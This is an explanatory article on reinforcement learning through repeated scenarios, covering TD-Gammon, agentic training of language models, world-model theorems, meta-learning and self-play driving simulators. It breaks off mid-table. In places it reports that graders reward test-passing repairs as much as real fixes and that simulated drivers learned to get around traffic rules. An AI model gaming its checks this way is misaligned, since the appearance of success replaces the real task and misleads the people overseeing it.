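# Iterated scenario training and the capabilities its designers did not foresee

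## What training on repeated scenarios is

Iterated scenario training is a way to make a computer system better at a task by putting it through a very large number of situations, scoring how each one ends, and adjusting the system after each batch of scores. A situation can be a game of backgammon, a simulated drive, a piece of broken software to repair, or a question about a future event. The name isn't an established technical term, and researchers publish the relevant work under other headings, mainly reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical score.

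The score depends only on how a scenario ends, so it doesn't constrain how the system gets there. During training, the system can develop abilities, including some predictive ones, that its designers never asked for or tested.

### The training loop

A scenario has a start, choices to make and an outcome that someone can score. The system brings to it a policy, the learned rule that turns what the system observes into what it does. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and the rule sits in the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix how it responds. Training then runs in a loop:

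1. Draw a batch of scenarios.
2. Let the policy act in each one until it ends.
3. Score each outcome. The score is the reward.
4. Adjust the parameters so that actions which led to high reward become more probable.
5. Go back to the first step with the changed policy.

The fourth step does the real work. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of such training for large language models, start their account of it with REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms of its type. For each action it changes the parameters in proportion to

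(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the ∇ term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected reward in that situation.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one programming task. Two pass and earn a reward of 1, six fail and earn 0, and the baseline is the average reward, 0.25. The update makes every step of a passing attempt more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and every step of a failing attempt less probable, with a weight of 0.25. Within a passing attempt, clever steps, pointless steps and lucky guesses are all reinforced equally. This is crude, and Zhang and colleagues list high variance among the method's drawbacks. It works because pointless steps are about as common in failing attempts as in passing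 ones, so over many attempts the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel, while steps that helped become more probable without anyone having to identify them.

### Repetition, variety and difficulty

"Repeated" can mean several things, and the differences affect what a system learns.

The simplest method is to run the same scenarios repeatedly. A system can then score well by memorising things that may be useless elsewhere. For example, *Agent World Model* (2026) built simulated software environments, each with its own database and tools, and trained language models to carry out tasks in them. Training on only 10 environments made performance much worse, probably because the model overfitted. Performance improved substantially with 100 environments and further with 526.

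A designer can instead draw fresh scenarios from a fixed range. In *ReSyn* (2026), each environment consists of a problem generator and a verifier, a program that checks the answer. The generator can produce new problems of the same type indefinitely, so remembering old answers no longer helps the model. Variety in the range still matters. When the developers spread the same total number of problems over more environments, results on other tests improved substantially.

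Or the scenarios can get harder as the learner improves, which is called a curriculum. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes RLVE, a system that raises the difficulty across 400 environments whenever accuracy passes 90%. This helps because the model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail. Every reward then equals the average, so R − b in the update rule is zero. *SWE-Universe* (2026), a collection of coding tasks, filters its tasks before training by removing those that prove too easy or too hard when the untrained model tries them.

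In self-play, the other participants in the scenario are copies of the learner, so the opposition improves whenever the learner does, and nobody has to write a curriculum. Developers have used self-play for board games and, more recently, for simulated driving. It also gives designers less control over the scenarios. They set the rules of the game, but the positions that come up late in training depend on what the system has learned by then.

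### A value estimate is already a prediction

Many game-playing systems learn a second thing besides how to act, namely how good their situation is. Take a program that keeps one number for each board position, its estimate of the chance of winning from there. It values the present position at 0.5. It moves, the opponent replies, and the program values the new position at 0.8. The game has gone better than the first number implied, so the program shifts that number a fraction of the way towards the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the fraction is one tenth:

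0.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53

If the same sequence comes up again, the estimate rises to 0.557. At the end of a game, the result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, replaces the next estimate. Over many games, the results affect the estimates for the last positions first, then those for earlier positions, back to the opening. The method is called temporal-difference learning because it learns from the difference between estimates at successive times.

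The 0.53 is a prediction that the chance of winning an unfinished game is 53%. Nobody gave the program a correct answer for that position. To choose a move, the program compares the positions it could reach and picks the one with the highest number, so the quality of its play depends directly on its predictions. In this example, the designers asked for the prediction and know where in the program to find it.

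### TD-Gammon

The first well-documented case of a system reaching expert strength this way is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned partly from games against itself in the 1950s, but it never played at expert level. In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their checkers around the board, and a player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the beginning.

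*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimated from a backgammon position how the game would end. A typical roll allows about 20 legal moves. The network scored the position each move would produce, and the program played the move with the best score. The program chose moves for both sides this way. After every move, the temporal-difference rule corrected the previous estimate and, with decreasing strength, the estimates before it.

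The network started with random parameters, so it played randomly. Its early games often ran to several hundred turns and sometimes several thousand, while games between people last 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit enemy checkers, avoid leaving its own exposed and build defended points. Subtler ideas took tens of thousands of games. For instance, the network at first gave a fixed value to holding a particular point, but later that value depended on where the other checkers stood.

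After playing 200,000 games against itself, Tesauro's best network without built-in backgammon knowledge matched Neurogammon, his earlier program. This was an achievement because Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games, used hand-made features that encoded expert concepts, and had won the 1989 computer championship. Tesauro then gave the new network those features. Later versions also looked further ahead before moving, and version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games.

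| Version | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Three leading players, two of them former world champions | Lost 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top tournament players | Lost 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie, former world champion | Lost 1 point over 40 games |

Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, and these versions mixed self-play with human knowledge. The 200,000-game network, which played at a strong intermediate level, is therefore better evidence of what self-play can do alone.

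TD-Gammon's effect on expert opinion is more striking than its match results. For some 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving a single checker from the 6 point to the 5 point and risking a hit for the chance of a strong position. TD-Gammon rated "splitting" higher, which means moving one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point. Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the move and won tournaments with it, and by 1995, Tesauro writes, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play. The published analysis came from playing each position out thousands of times with TD-Gammon making the moves, so it could not independently check the program's judgment, though the tournament results come closer to doing so.

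Tesauro also reports that the network's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although choosing between good moves often requires finer distinctions than that. The network still played well because the positions it compared were nearly alike, so its errors were nearly alike too and cancelled in the comparison. It was much better at ranking moves than at forecasting results, and a test of its forecasts alone would have badly underrated it.

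He also attributes part of the program's success to the dice, which pushed it into positions it would not have chosen. In a game without chance, two copies of one learner can settle into a narrow set of positions and develop a terrible strategy that happens to work there. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go, but they turned out to be avoidable. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go through self-play alone.

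### Language models and automatic graders

TD-Gammon started from random numbers, but a language model has already learned a great deal before its first scored scenario, because its developers first train it to predict text. The model this produces is called a base model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words, and in this case pieces of images too). Because scored training comes afterwards, it is harder than in backgammon to tell what the scores added.

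In the early form of this training, each scenario ended after the model wrote one reply to one prompt and received a score that reflected human preferences. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with what they call agentic reinforcement learning, in which the model takes many steps, uses tools, sees the results and often receives its reward only when the task is complete. Automatic graders make this practical on a large scale. These programs check the outcome, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running a piece of software's tests.

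Coding scenarios often come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Developers collect reports of real bugs together with the changes that fixed them, then rebuild the software as it was before the fix. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this method and another in which the developers plant new bugs in working software. They remove the test files that would reveal a planted bug, so that the model cannot use them as a shortcut. In *SWE-Universe*, the only reward for an attempt of up to 200 turns is a pass or fail result from a script.

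*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives an unusually specific count of the agentic tasks in one model's training:

| Kind of task | Number | Setting | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Synthesised |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| General tasks with tools | 4,417 | Synthesised | Synthesised |

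That makes just over 85,000 tasks. A month later the electronics company Xiaomi listed larger sets in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026): 150,000 search tasks, 90,000 coding tasks drawn from real bugs and 50,000 general ones. Xiaomi also reports that training on the coding tasks improved the model at other agentic work, mathematics and general reasoning. Xiaomi measured this itself, but if the result holds, the training tasks are a poor guide to what improved.

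Most of these scenarios are machine-generated. DeepSeek used an automated agent to build 1,827 environments for the general tasks, and in *ReSyn* a language model writes both the problems and the programs that grade them. The output needs checking. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of machine-made websites for training, only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed before three rounds of automated repair raised the figure to 90.7%. Models trained on the unrepaired sites learned little, because faults in the websites caused many of their failures. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, each field has its own tests of whether an environment is correct, and none of them carries over to another field.

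### What designers choose and what training finds

Designers choose the scenarios, or at least the program that generates them, and they choose the score. They deliberately leave the method for training to find. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game, so designers reward winning instead.

Tesauro wrote no rule about opening moves, and the program learned its preference for splitting by playing games. Similarly, *ReSyn* lists backtracking and self-checking among the behaviours of language models trained on mathematics and code, although a grader that looks only at the final answer scores neither directly. Such a grader also gives the same score to a repair that fixes the fault and one that only passes the tests. A developer can therefore have every scenario and every score and still have no description of the method the system learned.

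## Why learning to act can require learning to predict

Tesauro built TD-Gammon to predict the result of a game, so he knew that it made predictions and where to find them. Many systems have no component built for prediction, and training adjusts their policy directly. Researchers call these systems model-free, in contrast to model-based systems, which learn to predict the effects of actions and use the predictions to plan. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, trace the case for model-free systems to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. On this view, a machine does not need an internal copy of its surroundings because it can look at them whenever it needs to. If Brooks was right, a system trained only on outcomes might act well without predicting anything.

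Two theoretical arguments suggest that learning to act can require learning to predict. First, an agent can't do nearly as well as possible at a wide range of goals without information about how its environment responds to its actions. Second, when scenarios differ in some hidden respect, training pushes a network with memory to infer that difference. Both arguments assume conditions that real systems only partly meet.

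This information is usually called a "world model". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that people use the term loosely, for video generators, learned simulators and sometimes even policies. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, to mean a set of estimates of the probability that a given action, taken in a given state, leads to a given next state. Anyone with all these estimates can work out how likely any plan is to succeed. The estimates don't have to be in a separate part of the system.

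### The world-model theorem

The theorem concerns simple environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, and these probabilities never change.

The agent receives a goal as well as an observation. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. These can be combined into a sequence, and a goal can allow more than one sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine step by step or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth of a goal, written n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so a repair with ten steps has a depth of 10.

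The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it with probability at least 0.72. The agent therefore isn't penalised for failing at goals that no policy could reliably achieve. An agent with δ = 0 does as well as the best possible policy, and one with δ = 1 may never achieve the goal.

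Now take any agent whose failure rate is at most δ on every goal of depth up to n, where n is more than 1. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices alone determine an estimate of each P, and that the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

Here are some values:

| P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
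| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.002 |

The third row shows that, surprisingly, an agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate still encodes the probability to within 0.1, as long as the guarantee covers goals 501 steps deep. In the fourth row, the error of 0.002 is twice the probability itself, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without having a usable estimate of how likely rare accidents are.

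The theorem holds for any agent architecture and any training method. It differs from some older results that sound similar. Leonard Savage's theorem on rational choice shows that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences chooses as if it had beliefs and a utility function, but those beliefs may be false. The "good regulator theorem" of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) is often said to show that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the best controller follows a deterministic policy, which could mean taking the same action in every state. Their own theorem is about the environment's true probabilities, and it assumes only that the agent is competent, which testers can measure.

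### Reading a probability out of an agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the probabilities, and a small case is easy to do by hand. Suppose that when a robot pushes a door, the door sticks with probability 0.3. We want to recover the 0.3 from the robot's choices, without watching the door.

We give the robot a goal with ten trials. In each trial it has to go to the door and push it. At the start, it presses either a green button or a red one. To succeed, the door must stick at most k times out of ten if the robot pressed green, or more than k times if it pressed red. How often the door sticks depends on chance, so to succeed as often as possible, the robot has to press the button for the more likely result.

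| k | Chance of sticking at most k times | Chance of sticking more than k times | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

As we raise k, the robot switches from red to green at k = 3, and 3 out of 10 is 0.3. The match is partly luck, because any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36 would produce a switch at the same k, though more trials would narrow this range.

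Ten trials correspond to a goal depth of 21, because the button counts as one sub-goal and each trial adds two more, pushing the door and getting the required outcome. A depth of 51 in the earlier table therefore means 25 trials, and a depth of 501 means 250.

The procedure works even if the robot makes some mistakes. Pressing green at k = 2 would succeed with probability 0.38 when 0.62 was available, a failure rate of 0.38. Pressing red at k = 3 would give a failure rate of 0.46. So any robot with a failure rate below 0.38 has to switch at exactly 3. A worse robot might switch early or late, but its switch would still narrow the range the probability could be in.

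Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model. The procedure needs only the agent's choices, so in principle an outsider could use it on a system whose internals are secret.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked fairly well. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. For the agents trained on 10,000 steps, increasing the depth from 10 to 100 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but increasing it to 600 only cut the error to 0.031. The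 remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned, since deeper goals barely reduced it.

However, these agents were model-based, meaning that they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with the estimates. The extraction procedure had no access to those estimates, so the experiment is a fair test of the procedure. It isn't evidence that a model-free agent acquires a world model during training, because the designers had built one into these agents. The evidence for model-free agents comes from the proof and from research on the internals of trained networks, such as the discovery of plans in a model-free agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

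### Which goals force an agent to predict

An agent that only has to reach its goal with its next action doesn't need a world model, as Richens and colleagues also prove. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Suppose a robot has one chance to get through either of two doors. It should pick the more reliable door whether the doors open 90% and 80% of the time or 9% and 8%, so its choice doesn't reveal the actual probabilities. With several steps, the probabilities matter, because whether the robot should keep pushing a door or walk around the building depends on how often the door opens.

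This suggests that training on long agentic tasks pushes a language model harder towards learning how its environment responds than scoring single replies did. That is an extrapolation, because the original theorem assumes full observation and a deterministic policy, while a language model working on a real codebase can't see the whole state of its environment and its choices are partly random.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its proof for random policies requires δ to be below 0.5. To see why, consider a robot that flips a coin to choose between the red and green buttons. It succeeds exactly half the time for every k. Since no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, the robot's failure rate on these goals is never above 0.5, yet its choices contain no information about the door.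 When δ is below 0.5, the agent has to favour the likelier button whenever the two chances are far enough apart, and this reveals the probability, though less precisely. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 250 trials, Cifuentes's formula gives a largest error of about 0.046, compared with 0.033 for a deterministic agent.

The theorem also extends to partial observation, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. Even if the robot's sensors gave the same reading everywhere, the theorem would still apply, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and the robot can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The goals also have no deadline, so after pressing a button, the robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times, and no plan would do better. It needs to know about the door only to choose the button. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make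 the result false. If the goals referred to the robot's observations instead of the true states, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world at all.

He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "Sticks exactly three times out of ten" covers 120 different orders of events, and the original proof combines many such goals. Cifuentes's version compares two sequences. For instance, we can ask the robot to choose between the door sticking on the next push and the door opening on each of the next s pushes. The chance of sticking once is 0.3. The chance of opening three times in a row is 0.34, and four times in a row 0.24. A perfect robot therefore prefers three openings to one sticking, but prefers one sticking to four openings. Those two choices place the probability of sticking between 0.276 and 0.318, a narrower range than the ten trials gave.

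Even so, these goals are very close to direct questions about probabilities. If an agent reliably makes the right choice between "at most three" and "more than three", it's unsurprising that its choices reveal the number. Developers don't train systems on goals like this. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient, but leave finding them to future work. Until someone finds sets that resemble ordinary training tasks, we know a general enough agent contains a world model, but we can't say whether a particular trained system is general enough.

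If a system contains an accurate world model, the model's transition probabilities are sufficient to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal in the same environment, including goals that never came up in training. Richens and colleagues suggest that emergent capabilities can arise this way, because training on varied tasks forces the agent to learn a world model that also supports tasks nobody trained it for. However, an agent may have this information without being able to plan with it.

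The theorem also implies that no agent can be reliably competent at long and varied goals in an environment whose behavior no human or machine can learn.

### Learning to infer what a scenario hides

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed environment, but in iterated scenario training the environment often changes from one scenario to the next. The opponent may have a different style, the software may have a different structure, or the road may be wetter than it looks. Zhu observes that an agent in an unknown environment can identify it from what has happened so far. A policy with memory can do this, and training rewards it for doing so.

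This is usually called meta-learning, or learning to learn. Learning happens at two speeds. Training changes the network's parameters between batches of scenarios. Within a scenario, the parameters stay fixed and only the contents of the network's memory change.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give an example with coins:

1. Draw a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and keep that chance hidden.
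2. Before each toss, have the network state a probability of heads.
3. After each toss, charge a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result.
4. After a batch of coins, adjust the parameters to reduce the total penalty. Clear the memory before each new coin.

Suppose that a coin has come up heads three times in four tosses. The obvious prediction for the next toss is 3/4, but the best one is 4/6. To see why, consider all the training coins that began with three heads in four tosses. Some are strongly biased towards heads, and others are close to fair and happened to land that way. If θ is a coin's chance of heads, the average chance across this group is

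∫ θ × θ³(1−θ) dθ / ∫ θ³(1−θ) dθ = (1/30) / (1/20) = 4/6

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The term θ³(1−θ) weights each possible coin by how likely it was to produce those tosses, as Bayes' rule requires. For any number of tosses, the result simplifies to (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2).

Nobody gives the network this formula or the value of θ. Among coins that began this way, predicting 4/6 results in an average penalty of 0.637, compared with 0.654 for 3/4 and 0.693 for 1/2. Training lowers the average penalty, so it moves the network towards 4/6.

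The same argument applies to any hidden feature of a scenario. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is

Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past)

where θ now stands for whatever the scenario hides, and the sum runs over everything it could be. In words, the network should take the prediction that each possibility would imply and average them, giving more weight to possibilities that fit what has happened so far. Doing this calculation explicitly is usually infeasible. Ortega and colleagues point out that training avoids it, because scenarios drawn at random that share the same history already contain each possibility in the right proportion. The argument assumes that the network is capable of representing the answer, that it trains on enough scenarios, and that training finds the minimum.

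In the coin example, a small network managed this. Ortega and colleagues trained 20 memory cells on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten tosses long. When they plotted the memory states, they found a grid much like the one a hand-written program would use to count heads and tails.

Prediction was the explicit task there, but cases that reward only acting are more relevant here. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, which reward only acting. A bandit task works like a pair of slot machines with unknown payouts. The agent has 20 pulls and receives whatever the machines pay. It has to use some pulls to find out which machine is better and the rest to profit from what it found. The designers never asked the agent to estimate the payouts.

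Mathematicians know the best possible strategy for all 14 tasks, so the team could compare the networks with it. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the best strategy. Separate training runs differed early on but converged on the same behaviour. In the simplest bandit tasks, where each pull either wins or loses, the best strategy depends on the number of wins and losses at each machine. An agent that matches it has to track something equivalent to those counts. In this setting, which is simple enough to check, rewarding action produced inference about a hidden quantity.

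The team also compared the networks' internal states with those of the ideal Bayesian agent. They trained a second, smaller network to translate the states of one into the states of the other, and checked whether the translated state produced the same output. Translating from the trained network to the ideal agent worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed, probably because the network kept information it didn't need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads call for the same prediction, so the ideal agent stores them identically. The network may store them differently, because training doesn't penalise the extra detail.

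In studies of this kind, being able to read a quantity from a network's memory doesn't show that training put it there or that the network uses it. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks did well on the comparison of states. A large network with random parameters tends to hold a distinct trace of everything it has received, from which a flexible enough translator can recover the counts. Mikulik and colleagues therefore require the outputs to match as well as the states.

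They also say the finding may not extend to complex tasks, where the best strategy may be beyond what the network can represent, or training may settle on a worse one. They say further study is needed to understand what meta-learning produces in those cases.

### How varied the scenarios have to be

Inference helps only if scenarios differ. In an example from Ortega and colleagues, an agent trained in one maze learns the way through it, while an agent trained in mazes drawn from a broad class learns a general method for exploring new ones.

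The coins show how the range of training scenarios shapes what a network learns. The following figures come from applying the formula above to three different sets of training coins:

| Coins in training | Prediction after 3 heads in 4 tosses | Prediction after 10 heads in 10 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| One coin, chance of heads 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Two coins, 0.3 and 0.7, equally common | 0.64 | 0.70 |
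| Every chance from 0 to 1, equally common | 0.67 | 0.92 |

A network trained on a single coin doesn't have to look at the tosses. A network trained on two coins learns to work out which one it has been given, but it can never predict a probability of heads above 0.7, no matter how many tosses it sees of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. All three networks would be ideal on their own training scenarios, so testing them only on those scenarios would reveal no fault in any of them.

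The program that generates the scenarios supplies the Bayesian prior, which is the set of assumptions about what is likely before any evidence comes in. Its designer therefore chooses a prior, perhaps without thinking of it that way. If the program's pedestrians always stop at the kerb, ideal training will produce a policy that assumes pedestrians always stop there.

Neither theory gives a number of scenarios that a developer could aim for. Ortega and colleagues identify the best solution once there are many draws from a range, but not how many different mazes a network must train on before a general method does better than memorising them. That number depends on the network, the training method and the kind of task. Task performance in *Agent World Model* improved with more training environments, which fits this account, but the study didn't test for Bayesian inference.

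When a scenario runs longer than any in training, the network enters memory states that training never shaped, and its behaviour depends on how well it generalises. In the examples that Mikulik and colleagues show, agents trained on 20 steps still matched the ideal strategy at 30. The world-model theorem requires the variety to be in the goals. Goals that the agent can achieve in a single step aren't enough, but it doesn't have to master every goal of depth n, since the proof uses only a small subset of them.

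### Accurate prediction without the underlying law

Richens and colleagues state an important limit of their theorem. It proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one, for example to plan. Suppose someone has a list of the best route between every two addresses in a city. A patient reader could reconstruct much of the road map from the list, but the person who follows it may never have seen a map and may be lost as soon as a road closes.

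An experiment on planetary orbits shows that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model to predict the paths of planets. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of those paths in the early 1600s, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The team wanted to know whether the model had learned Newton's force law.

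Accurate predictions couldn't settle this, so the researchers devised what they call an inductive bias probe. They give the model a small amount of new data and look at how it extrapolates. Many patterns fit a few data points, so the extrapolation shows which patterns the model tends toward. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate in line with gravitational forces. Theirs didn't, although it predicted the paths very well. The researchers also ran symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the model's force predictions and got a nonsensical law of force.

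A shortage of training data seems an unlikely explanation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that gravitational forces did not emerge in a transformer (the type of network behind language models) about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, even when it was trained on as many as 20 billion tokens. The study describes the reason for this failure as unclear and takes it as its central question.

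The result doesn't contradict the world-model theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to the orbit model, which takes no actions and has no goals. Even if it did, a system that reliably predicted each planet's next position would have a world model under Richens and colleagues' definition, which covers only what happens next, whether or not the system represented gravity. The meta-learning argument likewise identifies the best predictions for the training scenarios but doesn't specify the internal method that produces them.

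Knowing why things happen, as well as what will happen, becomes important when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Tom Everitt (2024), under which an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Such a model contains strictly more information than the transition probabilities. Suppose that a lamp and its switch always change together. An agent can predict both perfectly without knowing which controls the other, and as long as the wiring stays the same, it can achieve any goal that involves them. Once somebody disconnects the lamp, the agent needs to know which controls the other.

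There is good reason to expect training on varied, multi-step scenarios to produce predictive abilities that nobody asked for, but much less reason to expect those abilities to survive a change in the rules. Vafa and colleagues found that the difference matters in practice, since models that did better on their probe also performed better after further training on new tasks that depended on the same world model.

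## Capabilities observed in driving, games and forecasting

Driving is a good place to look for predictive abilities that designers did not ask for, because crossing a junction safely depends partly on guessing where other cars will go. Since 2025, several teams have trained simulated drivers by self-play, without recordings of human driving, and then checked which human driving habits appeared. The simulated drivers became very good at avoiding collisions, but they learned traffic rules much less reliably and sometimes learned to get around them.

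### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fast driving simulator called Gigaflow. Each simulated world held up to 150 road users, including cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by copies of one neural network. Each road user started at a random place on a map and had a series of points to reach. Training covered 1.6 billion km, about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

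The reward had about ten parts. Drivers earned reward for reaching their points, making progress and staying centred in a lane. They lost reward for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light. The team randomised the weights on most of these parts, so some drivers were cautious, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Each driver was given its own weights but not other drivers' weights or destinations. The team also made up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles, and made up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

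The reward has no term for merging or taking turns, but as training went on, the team saw cars perform zipper merges, in which two lanes of traffic alternate into one. Cars also got through congested roundabouts, cleared gridlocks, and made multi-point turns to drive around accidents. To find out when merging appeared, the team tested policies from different stages of training on a highway where an obstruction closes all but one lane.

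| Training so far (steps) | What the cars did at the obstruction |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Left their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | Avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got through |
| 5 billion | Started to merge, though cars in the leftmost lane usually failed |
| 10 billion | Sometimes merged from the leftmost lane |
| 100 billion | All got through without incident |

A developer who stopped after a billion steps could reasonably have concluded that this method produces cars that can't merge across several lanes.

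The policy has no planning component. It also has no memory, so it can't learn about another driver over time, as the agents in the slot-machine experiments learned about their machines. It responds only to the current scene, mainly the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Even so, it acted in ways that took account of what was likely to happen later. When the team blocked a road 156 m ahead, the car took a different route. It changed lanes when a scripted car cut into its lane, and it drove around a car that stopped unexpectedly ahead.

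Gigaflow also trains a second network to estimate total future reward, much as TD-Gammon estimated the result of a game. The team placed an imaginary car at every point on a stretch of road and plotted the estimates. For a stationary car, the estimate was low just in front of a moving vehicle. For a faster car, it was low behind the vehicle, where the car would run into it. Nobody had labelled any position as dangerous, but the network learned to anticipate collisions because they reduce the reward it was trained to estimate.

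The policy network and the network that estimated future reward didn't always respond to the same things. Adding a speeding car approaching a queue at a red light could lower the estimate without changing what the driver did, since the driver couldn't do anything about it. Someone who watched only the driving wouldn't know that the system had detected the danger. However, the two networks share no parameters, so the policy may not have had this information.

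### How good the Gigaflow results are

The same policy beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks without training on any of them. On the standard test routes of CARLA, a driving simulator, it scored 93 out of 100, compared with 90 for a hand-designed expert. On nuPlan's val14 test, which starts from recorded traffic, it scored 93.8, compared with 92.2. On Waymax, which also starts from recorded traffic, it collided in 0.43% of 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 collisions and judged that their policy could have avoided only five. In about 42% of the collisions, the car was already overlapping something when the scenario began, typically a pedestrian.

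The val14 result is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found that a program can largely solve this test by following its lane and checking for collisions. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that can't change lanes, scores 92.13 in a comparison by Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*. A high val14 score is therefore little evidence that a program can merge, and the obstruction experiment is much better evidence of that ability.

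Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that their cars drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, while people in the United States drive about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. These numbers aren't comparable, because in the simulated test every other car ran the same network with cautious settings, the team had removed the random disturbances used in training, and each car perceived vehicles as slightly larger than they were. The test shows that copies of this driver can share the road with very few incidents, but not how safely they would drive among people.

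The cars needed help learning to wait at red lights. The training method gives less weight to later rewards, so a long red light gives a driver a reason to run it. The designers avoided this by limiting red lights to 10 seconds in training. The resulting cars also waited at the longer lights they sometimes met in the benchmarks.

### The Tartu study

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia, aiming to eventually put it in a real car there. Their drivers were worse than Gigaflow's, but their study is more informative about what emerges because they tested traffic rules one by one.

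The team trained the network on a map of Tartu with 436 km of drivable lanes. The reward closely followed Gigaflow's, with penalties for hitting vehicles, hitting the road edge and crossing a red light. It contained nothing about yielding to other cars or how to treat pedestrians. The map marks "stop lines" where side roads meet main roads, and the network received these as input. The team treated them all as give-way lines, where a car has to stop only if somebody is coming, and did not penalize crossing them.

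The researchers trained two small networks for 8 to 10 days each. One was a transformer, which trained on 57 years of driving in that time. The other used an older, faster design called Deep Sets and trained on 630 years. The researchers then built scenarios by hand, had the transformer drive through them, and judged its behaviour themselves.

| Scenario | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car must change lanes before a turn | 128 | One turn from the wrong lane |
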